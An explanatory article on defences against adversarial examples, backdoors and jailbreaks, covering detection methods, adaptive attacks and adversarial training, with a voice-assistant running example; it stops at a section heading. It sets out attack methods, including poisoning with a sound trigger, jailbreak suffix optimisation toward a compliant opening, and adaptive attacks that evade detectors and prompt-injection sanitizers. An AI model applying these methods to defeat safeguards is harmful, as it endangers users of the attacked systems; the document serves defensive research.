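# Sample detection, optimisation-based defence and input purification against adversarial, backdoor and jailbreak attacks

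## What are the three attacks and the three families of defence?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. A spam filter, face recogniser or chatbot learns its behaviour from statistical patterns in its training examples. An attacker can exploit those patterns by crafting an input that the trained system handles wrongly, or can tamper with the examples before training. According to a taxonomy of such attacks by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), researchers fooled simple spam filters with crafted messages in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks with crafted inputs. Attackers have since targeted systems that process speech, video and text, and chat models trained to refuse dangerous requests.

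An **adversarial example** is an input altered, usually slightly, so that a normally trained model gives a wrong output. A **backdoor** is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training. It appears only when the input contains a **trigger**, such as a pattern, sound, word or style. A **jailbreak** is an input that gets a model to produce output its safety training taught it to refuse.

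Defences against the three attacks fall roughly into three families. Sample detection decides whether a sample is malicious, so that the defender can reject or remove it. Optimisation-based defence changes the model so that attacks fail. Input purification transforms an input before the model processes it, to destroy the malicious part while keeping the meaning.

### Three attacks on one voice assistant

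Suppose a household has a voice assistant that turns speech into text, answers questions with a language model and can unlock the front door. An attacker takes a harmless recording, "play some jazz", and adds a faint hiss computed to make the assistant transcribe the recording as "unlock the front door". This is feasible. NIST cites work by Carlini and Wagner, who altered existing waveforms very slightly so that a speech recogniser transcribed them as any text the two chose.

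Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, define an adversarial example by two conditions. The altered input must lie close to the original, and the model must get it wrong. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the original input, $y$ for its correct output and $\delta$ for the added change. The attacker then solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(f(x+\delta),\,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon .$$

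$L$ is the loss, which training minimises and which is large when the output is wrong. The limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. A common budget for images is 8/255 under the L-infinity norm, so no pixel value may change by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular output $t$, such as the unlock command, and minimises $L(f(x+\delta),t)$ instead.

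The usual method is projected gradient descent. The attacker computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each part of the input, steps in the direction that raises the loss, brings the result back within the budget if it exceeds it, and repeats, perhaps a thousand times. This resembles training, except that the input changes while the model's weights stay fixed.

A backdoor needs preparation. Here the attacker slips clips containing a dog's bark into the assistant's training recordings and labels them "unlock the front door". Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, write the result as joint training on clean and poisoned data:

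$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,L(f(x;\theta),\,y) + L(f(x';\theta),\,y')\,\big].$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, $x'$ a recording containing the bark (a poisoned sample) and $y'$ the attacker's label. The first term keeps the assistant accurate on ordinary speech, so the owner's tests reveal nothing unusual. The second trains it to associate the bark with the command. An attacker who only poisons data does not have to run this minimisation, because the victim does so by training on the mixed dataset. Poisoning a small share of the samples can be enough. Among the audio attacks surveyed by Wen and colleagues, one that used everyday sounds as triggers succeeded almost every time with 5% of the samples poisoned, and another succeeded more than 90% of the time with 1%.

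A jailbreak attacker wants a language model that takes spoken input to answer a request it refuses when asked plainly, such as how to make a weapon. The attacker varies the wording, the voice or the background sound, listens to the answer and tries again. Wen and colleagues describe this as an iterative procedure $G$ that turns a recording $x$ into $x^* = G(x)$, with $\|x^*-x\| \le \epsilon$, and repeats until the output $f(x^*)$ is the one the attacker wanted.

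For text, the search can have an explicit loss. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) gives the common form, in which the attacker appends a suffix $S$ to the harmful query and minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p\,(y^*_t \mid x_{\text{query}},\, S,\, y^*_{<t}).$$

Here $y^*$ is a compliant opening of $T$ tokens (word fragments), such as "Sure, here is how to". The loss is low when the model is likely to begin its answer with $y^*$, and the attacker hopes that the model will continue to comply after that opening.

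The budget $\epsilon$ in the survey's jailbreak formula is questionable. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that image researchers adopted a budget because replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack. The change has to be small enough that the picture still shows a cat. A jailbreak has no such requirement, because harmful instructions are harmful whatever prompt produced them. Role-play, long prompts and strings of gibberish all count, and Rando and colleagues conclude that no meaningful bound exists. A bound does make sense when the attacker hides the jailbreak in a sound that must seem innocent to bystanders. In other cases, the defender doesn't know how large the malicious part is or what form it takes.

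### When each attacker acts, and with what access

Adversarial and jailbreak attackers act at deployment, while a backdoor attacker acts both before and at deployment. NIST counts backdoor attacks as the only ones that require control of both training and test data. In the barking example, someone has to get the clips into the dataset and later play a bark near the microphone. Developers give the attacker an opening for the first step when they rely on third-party datasets or download a ready-made model, since an attacker can also tamper with the training code or the weights.

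Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. NIST calls an attack *white-box* when the attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data, and *black-box* when the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries and read the replies. *Grey-box* attacks fall in between. Computing the hiss by gradient descent requires white-box access, but an attacker without it can still estimate the gradient from replies, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries in recent methods. The attacker can also craft the hiss on a substitute model and play it to the real one, where it often still works.

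A jailbreaker may need only an ordinary user's access. White-box access allows the suffix search above, but gradients are a poor guide because text is made of discrete symbols, and Rando and colleagues observe that the best jailbreaks often come from human experts. This makes defences harder to test, since having human experts attack a thousand test cases is harder than running a program on them.

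### What each family does about it

Wen and colleagues state the three-way division in their survey of attacks on audio-visual models, which appeared in June 2025. A simple way to keep the families apart is to ask what the defence hands back. Detection returns a verdict, optimisation a changed model, and purification a changed input. Applied to the household assistant, they come to this:

| Attack | Sample detection | Optimisation | Input purification |
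|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial hiss | Reject the recording if a slight distortion changes its transcript | Retrain the recogniser on hissing clips with correct transcripts | Remove the hiss, then transcribe |
| Backdoor bark | Discard suspicious clips before training, or reject commands with a trigger | Fine-tune the recogniser until the bark loses its effect | Filter out sounds other than speech |
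| Jailbreak | Block the recording before the language model answers | Train the language model to refuse disguised requests too | Alter the recording so that the disguise breaks |

The bottom right cell differs from the two above it because removing a jailbreak's disguise leaves a harmful request, whereas removing the hiss or the bark leaves a harmless command that the assistant can carry out. Purifying a jailbreak therefore succeeds only if the model then refuses. When the disguise lies in the meaning, as with a request presented as part of a story, it is not obvious what a purifier should remove.

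Near the end of their survey, Wen and colleagues write that the three families of defence "can also serve as defensive strategies against jailbreak attacks, particularly through purification". Yet they open their chapter on defences by saying that no defence algorithms for jailbreaks are available, "especially for audio-visual-based multimodal models". As a general claim this is too strong, since a few months earlier Rando and colleagues listed several kinds of defence for language models, including external classifiers and random preprocessing of the prompt. In their closing chapter, Wen and colleagues limit the claim to audio-visual models and recommend borrowing defences from work on images and text. The one borrowed defence they describe fine-tunes a model so that a secret prompt triggers safe answers, which is optimisation rather than purification. For purification, they argue by analogy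 that adversarial perturbations may help a jailbreak, so removing them may hinder it. This is reasonable but needs testing on jailbreaks carried by images, sound and text.

Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, sort defences by stage in a model's life and use "purify" at three stages: cleaning a training set, removing a backdoor from a trained model, and denoising an input. From here on, purification means cleaning inputs unless the text says otherwise.

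The optimisation group in the survey by Wen and colleagues is even more loosely defined. It includes methods that retrain a network to withstand attack, but also a classifier that combines a wavelet transform of the sound with a support vector machine (an older kind of learning algorithm), and a navigation agent that judges from a speaker's tone whether to trust an instruction. A more useful working definition covers only defences that change the model, or a learned part attached to it, by solving an optimisation problem that rewards resistance to attack. This excludes both the wavelet classifier and the navigation agent.

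Other classifications differ. *Safety at Scale* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025) divides the defences of vision transformers, a common type of image model, into adversarial training, detection, robust architecture and purification. Some methods belong to two families under any classification, and for these it matters which part provides the protection. SpeechGuard, a backdoor defence for audio, first detects poisoned recordings and then masks parts of the sound to suppress the trigger. Another method in the survey purifies poisoned speech and also prunes the model, removing some of its weights while fine-tuning it on clean samples.

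### Measures

**Attack success rate** is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended result. **Clean accuracy** is accuracy on untouched inputs, and **robust accuracy** is accuracy on attacked inputs. Robust accuracy and attack success rate need not add up to 100%, because an attack can cause an error other than the one the attacker intended. For example, if the hiss makes the assistant hear "unload the front door", the transcript is wrong but the door stays shut.

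The success rate is less reliable for jailbreaks because someone has to decide whether an answer is harmful. Early studies searched the reply for stock phrases, while later ones mostly ask another language model to judge. Rando and colleagues list several problems with these judges. Many count any answer short of a refusal as a success, even a useless one. Attackers can also fool the judge. Finally, a defence whose filter resembles the judge may earn a near-perfect score while missing the same cases the judge misses.

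A defence can also do harm by rejecting harmless inputs. The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless samples that a detector wrongly flags. Even a low rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. If the assistant receives 100,000 commands a day, ten of them malicious, a detector with a 1% false positive rate rejects about 1,000 harmless commands to catch at most ten malicious ones. Researchers often summarise a detector by its **AUROC**, the probability that it scores a random malicious sample above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Because AUROC covers every threshold, a detector with a high value may still perform poorly at the strict thresholds that a product would need.

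For chat models, the corresponding measure of lost usefulness is the **benign refusal rate**, the share of harmless requests that the defended model refuses. The attack success rate means little without it because, as Rando and colleagues remark, a model that refuses everything is safe but useless.

### The attacker who knows the defence

All these numbers depend on which attacks the tester tries. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives the usual definition of an **adaptive attack**. The attacker designs it after the defender has completely specified the defence, uses that knowledge, and is limited only by the threat model (the stated assumptions about what an attacker can do). If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker can adapt the attack again.

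How the attacker adapts depends on the family. Against purification, the search for the hiss runs through the cleaning step $P$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; L\big(f(P(x+\delta)),\,t\big).$$

The attacker looks for added noise that still works after the input is cleaned. Some cleaning steps offer no usable gradient, and the standard workaround, described by Tramèr and colleagues, is to run the real cleaning step forwards but compute the gradient as though the step had left the input unchanged. If the step is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. Against a retrained model, the attacker computes gradients on the new weights. Against a detector, the attacker adds a term to the loss that penalises being caught. *Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* adds such a term to the suffix search. Suffixes from the plain search are so improbable as text, and disturb the model's internal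 activity so much, that detectors spot them easily, so testing a detector only on those suffixes is an easy test.

NIST treats adaptive attacks as a type of white-box attack, but an attacker can adapt without seeing inside the system. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) studies malicious instructions on web pages that an AI agent visits. Its adaptive attacker queries the defended agent for up to ten rounds and revises the page based on the responses, while its non-adaptive attacker uses one fixed pop-up and landing page per attack. Whether the attacker adapts can decide the result of a test. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tests a "sanitizer", a text purifier that rewrites the output of an agent's tools to remove planted instructions. Attacks got past it at a non-trivial rate only in the last stage of testing, when the attacker knew about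 the defence.

A defence is robust if no attack within the threat model succeeds against it. A failed attack is evidence of robustness only to the extent that it was a serious attempt to break the defence, so an attack that predates the defence or ignores it provides little evidence. Because robustness requires every attack to fail, *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends scoring image by image, counting an image as defended only if every attack in the set fails on it.

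Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they took from leading conferences, cutting accuracy well below the original claims. The designers of nearly all thirteen had already tested them against attacks they called adaptive, but had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same pattern for language models. They adaptively attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had originally been reported to keep attack success near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

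Tests in which the attacker does not know about the defence still have some value, because many real attackers make little effort. In a study described by NIST, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had merely cropped, masked or blurred images, so a defence that stops only crude attacks would have been of some use. But such tests measure how a defence performs against people who have not yet noticed it, and a deployed product cannot count on going unnoticed for long.

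## How does detection recognise an adversarial input?

A detector has the suspicious input but not the original, so it cannot measure the perturbation directly and has to look for side effects of the attack. The model's answer may change when the input changes slightly. The input may cause unusual activity inside the model, or one part of the input may contradict another. An attacker who works by trial and error also sends a series of near-identical queries.

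### Answers that change too easily

An attacker tunes a perturbation to one exact input, so a further small change often spoils it. A photograph of a cat, by contrast, still looks like a cat after mild blurring. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, built a detector on this difference. It runs the model on the image $x$ and on a simplified copy $s(x)$, then compares the two lists of class probabilities:

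$$\text{score}(x) = \| f(x) - f(s(x)) \|_1 .$$

The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. It is 0 when the lists are identical, and 2 when the model is certain of one class before the change and of another class after it.

One way to simplify a black-and-white image of a digit is to round every pixel to 0 or 1. Raising a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4 then has no effect on the simplified image, because both values round to 0. Rounding works poorly against attacks that change a few pixels a lot, but smoothing each pixel with its neighbours removes many of those changes. The detector therefore tries several simplifications and keeps the highest score.

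Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only harmless images, aiming for a false positive rate of about 5%. They then tested the detector on up to eleven attacks that were not designed to evade it. It caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST (handwritten digits) at a 4% false positive rate, 85% on CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures of ten kinds of object) at 5%, and 86% on ImageNet (larger photographs) at 8%. On CIFAR-10, however, it caught only 21% of the examples from the fast gradient sign method, one of the oldest and simplest attacks, possibly because that method makes larger changes than the squeezers can undo. The overall detection rate on CIFAR-10 also dropped to 62% when a stricter threshold reduced false positives to 1.28%.

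Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, applied the same idea to speech. WaveGuard transcribes a recording, transforms the sound, transcribes it again and compares the transcripts. The measure is the character error rate:

$$\text{CER}(a,b) = \frac{\text{edit distance}(a,b)}{\max(\text{length}(a),\,\text{length}(b))} .$$

The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other.

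In one WaveGuard example, a speaker says "this is no place for you", but the attacker's perturbation makes the recogniser transcribe it as "hey google". WaveGuard stores each sample of the waveform with fewer bits, and the transcript returns to "this is no place for you". Changing the 10-character "hey google" into the 24-character original takes 19 edits (14 insertions and 5 substitutions), so the score is 19/24, or about 0.79. With a threshold of, say, 0.3, WaveGuard rejects the recording. An unaltered recording of "i'm sure i don't know what you're talking about" keeps the same transcript, so it scores 0 and passes.

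The same transformation fails to expose a third recording, which comes from an attack designed to survive being played aloud in a room. The recogniser transcribes the original recording as "hey google cancel my medical appointment" and the transformed version as "hey de laggle cancel my medical appointment". That is 6 edits over 43 characters, a score of 0.14, which is below the detection threshold. Another transformation changes the transcript to "lady galogolfe and lygam amethurical appointment", which raises the score above the threshold.

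Hussain and colleagues tested WaveGuard on 100 recordings from the Mozilla Common Voice collection. When the attacker did not try to evade WaveGuard, the AUROC was at least 0.99 for two attacks that aimed to produce a chosen phrase, and 0.91 to 0.97 for a perturbation meant only to garble any recording. WaveGuard detected nearly all of the chosen-phrase attacks with no false positives. However, 100 harmless recordings are too few to establish a very low false-positive rate, because a detector with a true rate of 3% would still produce no false positives in about one such test in twenty.

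They then attacked WaveGuard themselves, with full knowledge of the transformation $g$. The attacker looks for a perturbation that produces the target phrase $t$ both before and after the transformation:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; L(f(x+\delta),\,t) + L(f(g(x+\delta)),\,t).$$

This defeated three of the five transformations (reduced precision, resampling and filtering). Their AUROC fell to between 0.11 and 0.45, which means the adversarial recordings now looked more stable than the harmless ones. The two that did better rebuild the sound, one from a mel spectrogram, a compressed record of loudness at different pitches that follows human hearing, and the other, linear predictive coding, from a model of the vocal tract. To beat these, the attacker needed peak changes above 2,100 on a scale of 32,768, compared with 81 for an undefended recogniser. Such noise is clearly audible,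 because the attacker has to put the false command into the part of the sound that carries speech.

This is the most encouraging adaptive result for any detector of this type, but the defenders ran the attack themselves. At a limit of 500, the attack often failed to produce the target phrase even before the transformation, so a better search might find a quieter attack. Defenders can miss attacks that work, as happened with feature squeezing. In their own adaptive test on MNIST, Xu and colleagues found that the attacker succeeded at most 1% of the time under the usual limit on pixel changes. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) then used stronger settings of existing attacks and readily got past the combined detector, with little visible distortion.

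### Unusual activity inside the model

Each layer of a neural network turns the input into a list of numbers, called features. In the late layers, the features of images of the same class tend to lie close together. An adversarial image that the model labels "dog" might lie where few real dog images do, even if it looks normal to a person.

Feinman and colleagues proposed measuring how crowded that place is. Write $h(x)$ for the features in the last hidden layer, and $X_t$ for the training images of the class $t$ that the model has just predicted. The density is

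$$\text{KDE}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|h(x)-h(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Nearby training images contribute almost 1 each and distant ones almost 0. The parameter $\sigma$ sets how close an image must be to count as near. The detector rejects inputs with a low density.

The Mahalanobis distance replaces the individual training images with their mean $\mu_t$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

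$$M(x) = \sqrt{(h(x)-\mu_t)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_t)} .$$

The covariance corrects for how much the features normally vary. A deviation of 4 counts as 1 in a direction where the standard deviation is 4, but as 8 where it is 0.5. Even a small shift can therefore make an input suspicious if it is in a direction in which real dogs hardly differ.

A detector can also learn from examples what abnormal features look like. Li and Li trained simple classifiers on the features of successive layers, and the first classifier caught 80% of adversarial examples generated with an early attack on ImageNet, with no false positives. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) repeated the test on other datasets with their own, stronger attack. The first classifier then caught 62% of adversarial examples on MNIST, with a 37% false positive rate, and 56% on CIFAR-10,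 with a 40% false positive rate. A neural network that Metzen and colleagues attached to the inner layers had caught 99% of examples from simple attacks, but it caught 81% from the stronger attack on CIFAR-10, with a 28% false positive rate. Neither test used an attack designed to evade the detector.

Density worked as a detection signal on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the adversarial image had a higher density than its original 80% of the time. A plausible reason is that an attack that pushes an image firmly into the target class can move it to the middle of that class, where density is high.

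### Parts that contradict each other

Real inputs contain redundancy. The words spoken in a video match the speaker's lip movements, and the first half of a sentence sounds much the same whether or not the second half follows. An attacker who computes a perturbation for the whole recording may break this consistency.

Yang and colleagues tested for it in speech with a detector that transcribes the opening of a recording on its own, then compares the result with the corresponding part of the full transcript. In the household example, the full recording of the doctored jazz request transcribes as "unlock the front door", but the first half alone might come out as "play so" or as nonsense. If the error rate between the two versions is large, the detector marks the recording as adversarial.

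The defence depends on the attacker optimising only the full recording, because an attacker who knows which parts have to agree can optimise for that agreement too. Yang and colleagues considered attackers who also optimised a stretch of the recording, and varied whether it matched the stretch the detector used. According to Hussain and colleagues, a later re-evaluation included stretches of several lengths in the attacker's loss and fooled the detector every time, with very little added noise.

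Comparing sound with video makes an attack harder if the attacker controls only one of them, for example by playing noise near a microphone while an independent camera films the speaker. Someone who uploads a video file controls both. Wen and colleagues list an attack on audio-visual models that already exploits timing and the relation between sound and image, so designers of detectors should not assume that attackers will leave that relation alone.

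### A trail of similar queries

An attacker who can't see a model's internals has to learn from its replies, usually through many failed attempts. Xu and colleagues point out that an online service would benefit greatly from detecting these failures. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing flagged 22% of failed attempts and 5% of harmless images. If each image were flagged independently, the chance of at least one flag would be 92% for ten failed attempts and 40% for ten harmless images. Simply counting flags would therefore catch many innocent users.

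Query-history detectors, also known as stateful detectors, store recent queries and raise an alarm when new ones are suspiciously similar to old ones. An attack that estimates a gradient has to send such near-copies, because it measures how small changes to an input affect the model's output. Ordinary users send them less often.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) compares a new detector of this type with an earlier one, Blacklight. It tests them against HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack, which both search step by step for the border between classes. On CIFAR-10, neither attack succeeded against either detector. On ImageNet, the new detector again stopped both, but HopSkipJump succeeded against Blacklight 35% of the time and the Boundary Attack succeeded 55% of the time. Their successful attacks took on average about 23,000 and 41,000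 queries respectively. An adaptive attack, OARS, produced adversarial examples against the new detector, but according to the paper only by adding so much noise that the examples no longer served their purpose.

An attack success rate of 0% is only useful if the detector does not also flag ordinary users who send near-copies, such as consecutive frames of a video. An attacker can also evade this kind of detection by crafting the example on a substitute model and sending the real model a single query, which leaves no series of similar queries to detect.

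### Why ten detectors failed in 2017

By 2017 many researchers had given up on classifying adversarial examples correctly and hoped that detecting them would be easier. Carlini and Wagner broke all ten detectors they tested, which came from seven papers. The detectors failed for different reasons, several of which are still relevant.

Some detectors, such as the feature classifiers above, had relied on weak tests, and others on a quirk of the data. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that adversarial MNIST digits differed from real ones in image components that normally barely vary. This was because MNIST images have a border of almost entirely black pixels, where the attacks left faint marks. An attacker can avoid changing the border, and the difference did not exist on CIFAR-10.

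Detectors consisting of a second neural network failed because an attacker can fool two networks much as easily as one. Against attacks that ignored them, two of these detectors caught about 98% of adversarial digits. Carlini and Wagner then merged classifier and detector into a single function $G$. It keeps the classifier's scores $Z_1, \dots, Z_N$ and adds one more class, "adversarial", with the score

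$$G(x)_{N+1} = (D(x)+1)\cdot\max_j Z_j(x).$$

Here $D(x)$ is positive when the detector flags the input as adversarial, which gives the extra class the highest score. Otherwise, an ordinary class has the highest score. A standard targeted attack on $G$ therefore both fools the classifier and evades the detector. The attack always succeeded, and on average it changed the image only about 10% more than when there was no detector.

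The most resistant detector ran the network many times with randomly chosen units switched off and flagged inputs whose results varied. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of adversarial examples from an attack that ignored it and 60% from the first adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner found that the adaptive attack had underperformed because its merged function was badly scaled for gradient descent. They replaced that function with the average loss over many fixed versions of the random network, and the new attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, it needed a change five times larger than without the defence, but the change was still invisible.

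Five of the ten detectors gave no extra robustness against a tailored attack, three gave a little, and two helped noticeably only on simple data. Carlini and Wagner recommended that future papers attack the detector directly, test on more than MNIST, and report the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

### Adaptive tests in 2025 and 2026

Testing has improved since then. *USAD* (2026) proposes a statistical test for adversarial images and evaluates it against attacks whose objective includes the detector's statistic. *Learning to Verify* (2026) also calls for testing detectors by attacking them directly, and acknowledges that detection can be as hard as robust classification when the attacker is fully informed.

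*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. Under a white-box attack on CIFAR-10 that targeted both the classifier and the detector, robust accuracy with the detector alone was only 21% to 23%, at a 5% false positive rate. The paper also tests the detector with a classifier trained to resist attack, so the robust accuracy of that combination can't be attributed to the detector alone.

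An adversarial patch is a small region, such as a printed sticker, that the attacker can change without limit. *SpaNN* (2025) tests its patch detector on photographs of pedestrians with patches optimised to evade it. Those patches also evaded several detectors that the attacker had not targeted, and two of these did far worse than their original papers had reported against adaptive attackers. Keeping the choice of detector secret may therefore offer little protection.

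*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares a wider range of defences, with more mixed results. Adaptive attacks easily bypassed SAC, but PAD remained robust. The paper argues that some defences rely on properties that every effective patch shares, so an attacker who removes those properties also weakens the patch. WaveGuard's two better transformations seem to work for a similar reason. Most other detectors look for side effects that an attack can succeed without.

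### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a good detector can always be turned into a good classifier, though perhaps an impractically slow one. Claims of easy detection therefore deserve suspicion if robust classification is very hard.

Let $f$ be a classifier that can also reject an input, written $\bot$. It is robust on an image $x$ with correct label $y$ at distance $\epsilon$ if two conditions hold:

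- It labels the untouched image correctly, so $f(x)=y$.
- For every $\hat{x}$ within $\epsilon$ of $x$, it either answers $y$ or rejects.

The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything. Tramèr uses $f$ to build a classifier that always gives a label. The classifier runs $f$ on an input $\hat{x}$ and returns $f$'s label if $f$ accepts. If $f$ rejects, the classifier searches all points within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that $f$ accepts, and returns the label $f$ gives that point. If there is none, it guesses.

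Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to get $\hat{x}$. If $f$ accepts $\hat{x}$, the label is right by the second condition. If $f$ rejects it, the search cannot come back empty, because the original $x$ lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and $f$ accepts $x$. The search may find some other point $x'$ first, but that does no harm. By the triangle inequality,

$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon .$$

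So $x'$ is also within $\epsilon$ of the original, where the only label $f$ can give is $y$. Any accepted point the search finds therefore gets the correct label. The same principle applies to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The converse also holds. A classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ becomes a detector robust at $\epsilon$ if it rejects any input that has a differently labelled point within $\epsilon/2$. With unlimited computing time, the option to reject therefore at most doubles the perturbation budget a defence can withstand.

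Tramèr used this to check fourteen published detectors. For each, he estimated the robust accuracy that its results implied at $\epsilon$, and compared this with the best classifier he knew of at $\epsilon/2$. Twelve implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Three detectors of the types described above were among them:

| Detector | Data | Budget $\epsilon$ | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at $\epsilon/2$ |
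|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature density | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (L2) | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 (L-infinity) | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 (L2) | at least 67% | 54% |

L2 is the straight-line distance between two images. The implied figures are cautious estimates, which Tramèr obtained in most cases by subtracting the false positives, the missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary errors from 100%. They still depend on the detectors' reported test results, and most of those tests used fixed attacks. One detector's reported success on MNIST was for a budget larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. With that budget an attacker can often replace a 3 with a real 8, so the test attack must have been far too weak.

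The argument does not prove that these detectors fail, because the search over the $\epsilon/2$ ball is intractable for a neural network and a slow classifier might be easier to build than a fast one. Tramèr doubts that it is, because the construction needs no extra training data and data seems to be the bottleneck. Adversarially trained models reach 100% robust accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training images and fall short only on new ones. Provable defences also fit the theory. The best certified classifier he cites reaches 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a certified detector reaches 37% at 8/255. Claiming much higher robust accuracy for a detector is in effect claiming a breakthrough in classification, and deserves the same scrutiny.

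The theorem does not apply to patches, because researchers usually measure a patch by the number of adjacent pixels it covers. That measure does not satisfy the triangle inequality that the proof requires.

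## How does optimisation make a model resist adversarial inputs?

If detecting adversarial inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly, a defender may as well aim for correct classification. The main method is adversarial training, in which the defender attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to classify the attacked inputs correctly.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training lowers the loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial training lowers it on the worst version of each image that the perturbation budget allows. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, write the problem as

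$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{(x,y)\in D}\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y).$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding perturbations that raise the model's loss, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed inputs. The defender has to solve the inner problem again for every batch, because a perturbation that fooled the model before a weight update may not fool it afterwards.

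The usual inner method is projected gradient ascent. This is the attack described earlier as projected gradient descent (PGD), under a name that fits better when the aim is to raise the loss. Under an L-infinity budget, each step is

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta + \alpha\cdot\text{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y))\big).$$

The step moves every pixel up or down by $\alpha$, whichever raises the loss, and then clips any change that exceeds the budget.

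Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, give typical settings for a ResNet-18, a small image network, on CIFAR-10. One training iteration goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of 256 labelled images.
2. Run ten steps of projected gradient ascent on each image. Each step changes a pixel by about 2/255, and the total change stays within 8/255.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, using their true labels.
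4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss.

The whole run goes through the dataset 200 times. Amini and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 in the standard way, which allows a comparison under the same strong attack:

| Budget | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.4% | 84.6% |
| 1/255 | 49.1% | 81.1% |
| 2/255 | 4.9% | 77.7% |
| 4/255 | 0.0% | 68.9% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 49.1% |

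The standard network misclassifies every image at a perturbation of 4/255, which people can hardly see. The adversarially trained network still classifies about half the images correctly at 8/255, the largest perturbation used in its training, but its accuracy falls to 12% at 16/255.

### An example with two weights

A linear classifier shows why this works, because its worst perturbation has an exact formula. Suppose the score is $w\cdot x$ with weights $w=(2,-1)$, and a positive score means "cat". The input $x=(0.5,\,0.3)$ is a cat and scores $2\times0.5-0.3=0.7$, so the classifier labels it correctly.

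The attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.3. Lowering the first coordinate by 0.3 costs $2\times0.3=0.6$ points of score, and raising the second by 0.3 costs another 0.3. In general,

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} w\cdot(x+\delta) \;=\; w\cdot x-\epsilon\,(|w_1|+|w_2|) \;=\; 0.7-0.3\times3 \;=\; -0.2 .$$

The decision flips. Any budget above $0.7/3\approx0.23$ would have been enough.

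The outer step now trains the model on the perturbed input $(0.2,\,0.6)$ with the label "cat". With the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-\text{score}})$ and a learning rate of 1, one gradient step changes the weights to about $(2.11,\,-0.67)$. The worst-case score rises from $-0.2$ to 0.02, so the attack no longer works on this input. An ordinary training step on the unperturbed input would have given weights of about $(2.17,\,-0.90)$ and a worst-case score of $-0.11$, so the attack would still work.

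Adversarial training mostly shrank the second weight. On this input, the second coordinate contributed little useful evidence but let the attacker shift the score by 0.3 points. Amini and colleagues similarly report that adversarial training makes neural networks rely less on features that small perturbations can change. Some of those features help classify ordinary images, which is one explanation for the drop from 94.4% to 84.6% in the table.

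A single large step finds the worst perturbation in a linear model. A neural network's gradient changes as the input changes, so the attacker needs several steps and may still miss the worst perturbation. Adversarial training therefore doesn't guarantee that the network will resist it.

### TRADES and the price of stability

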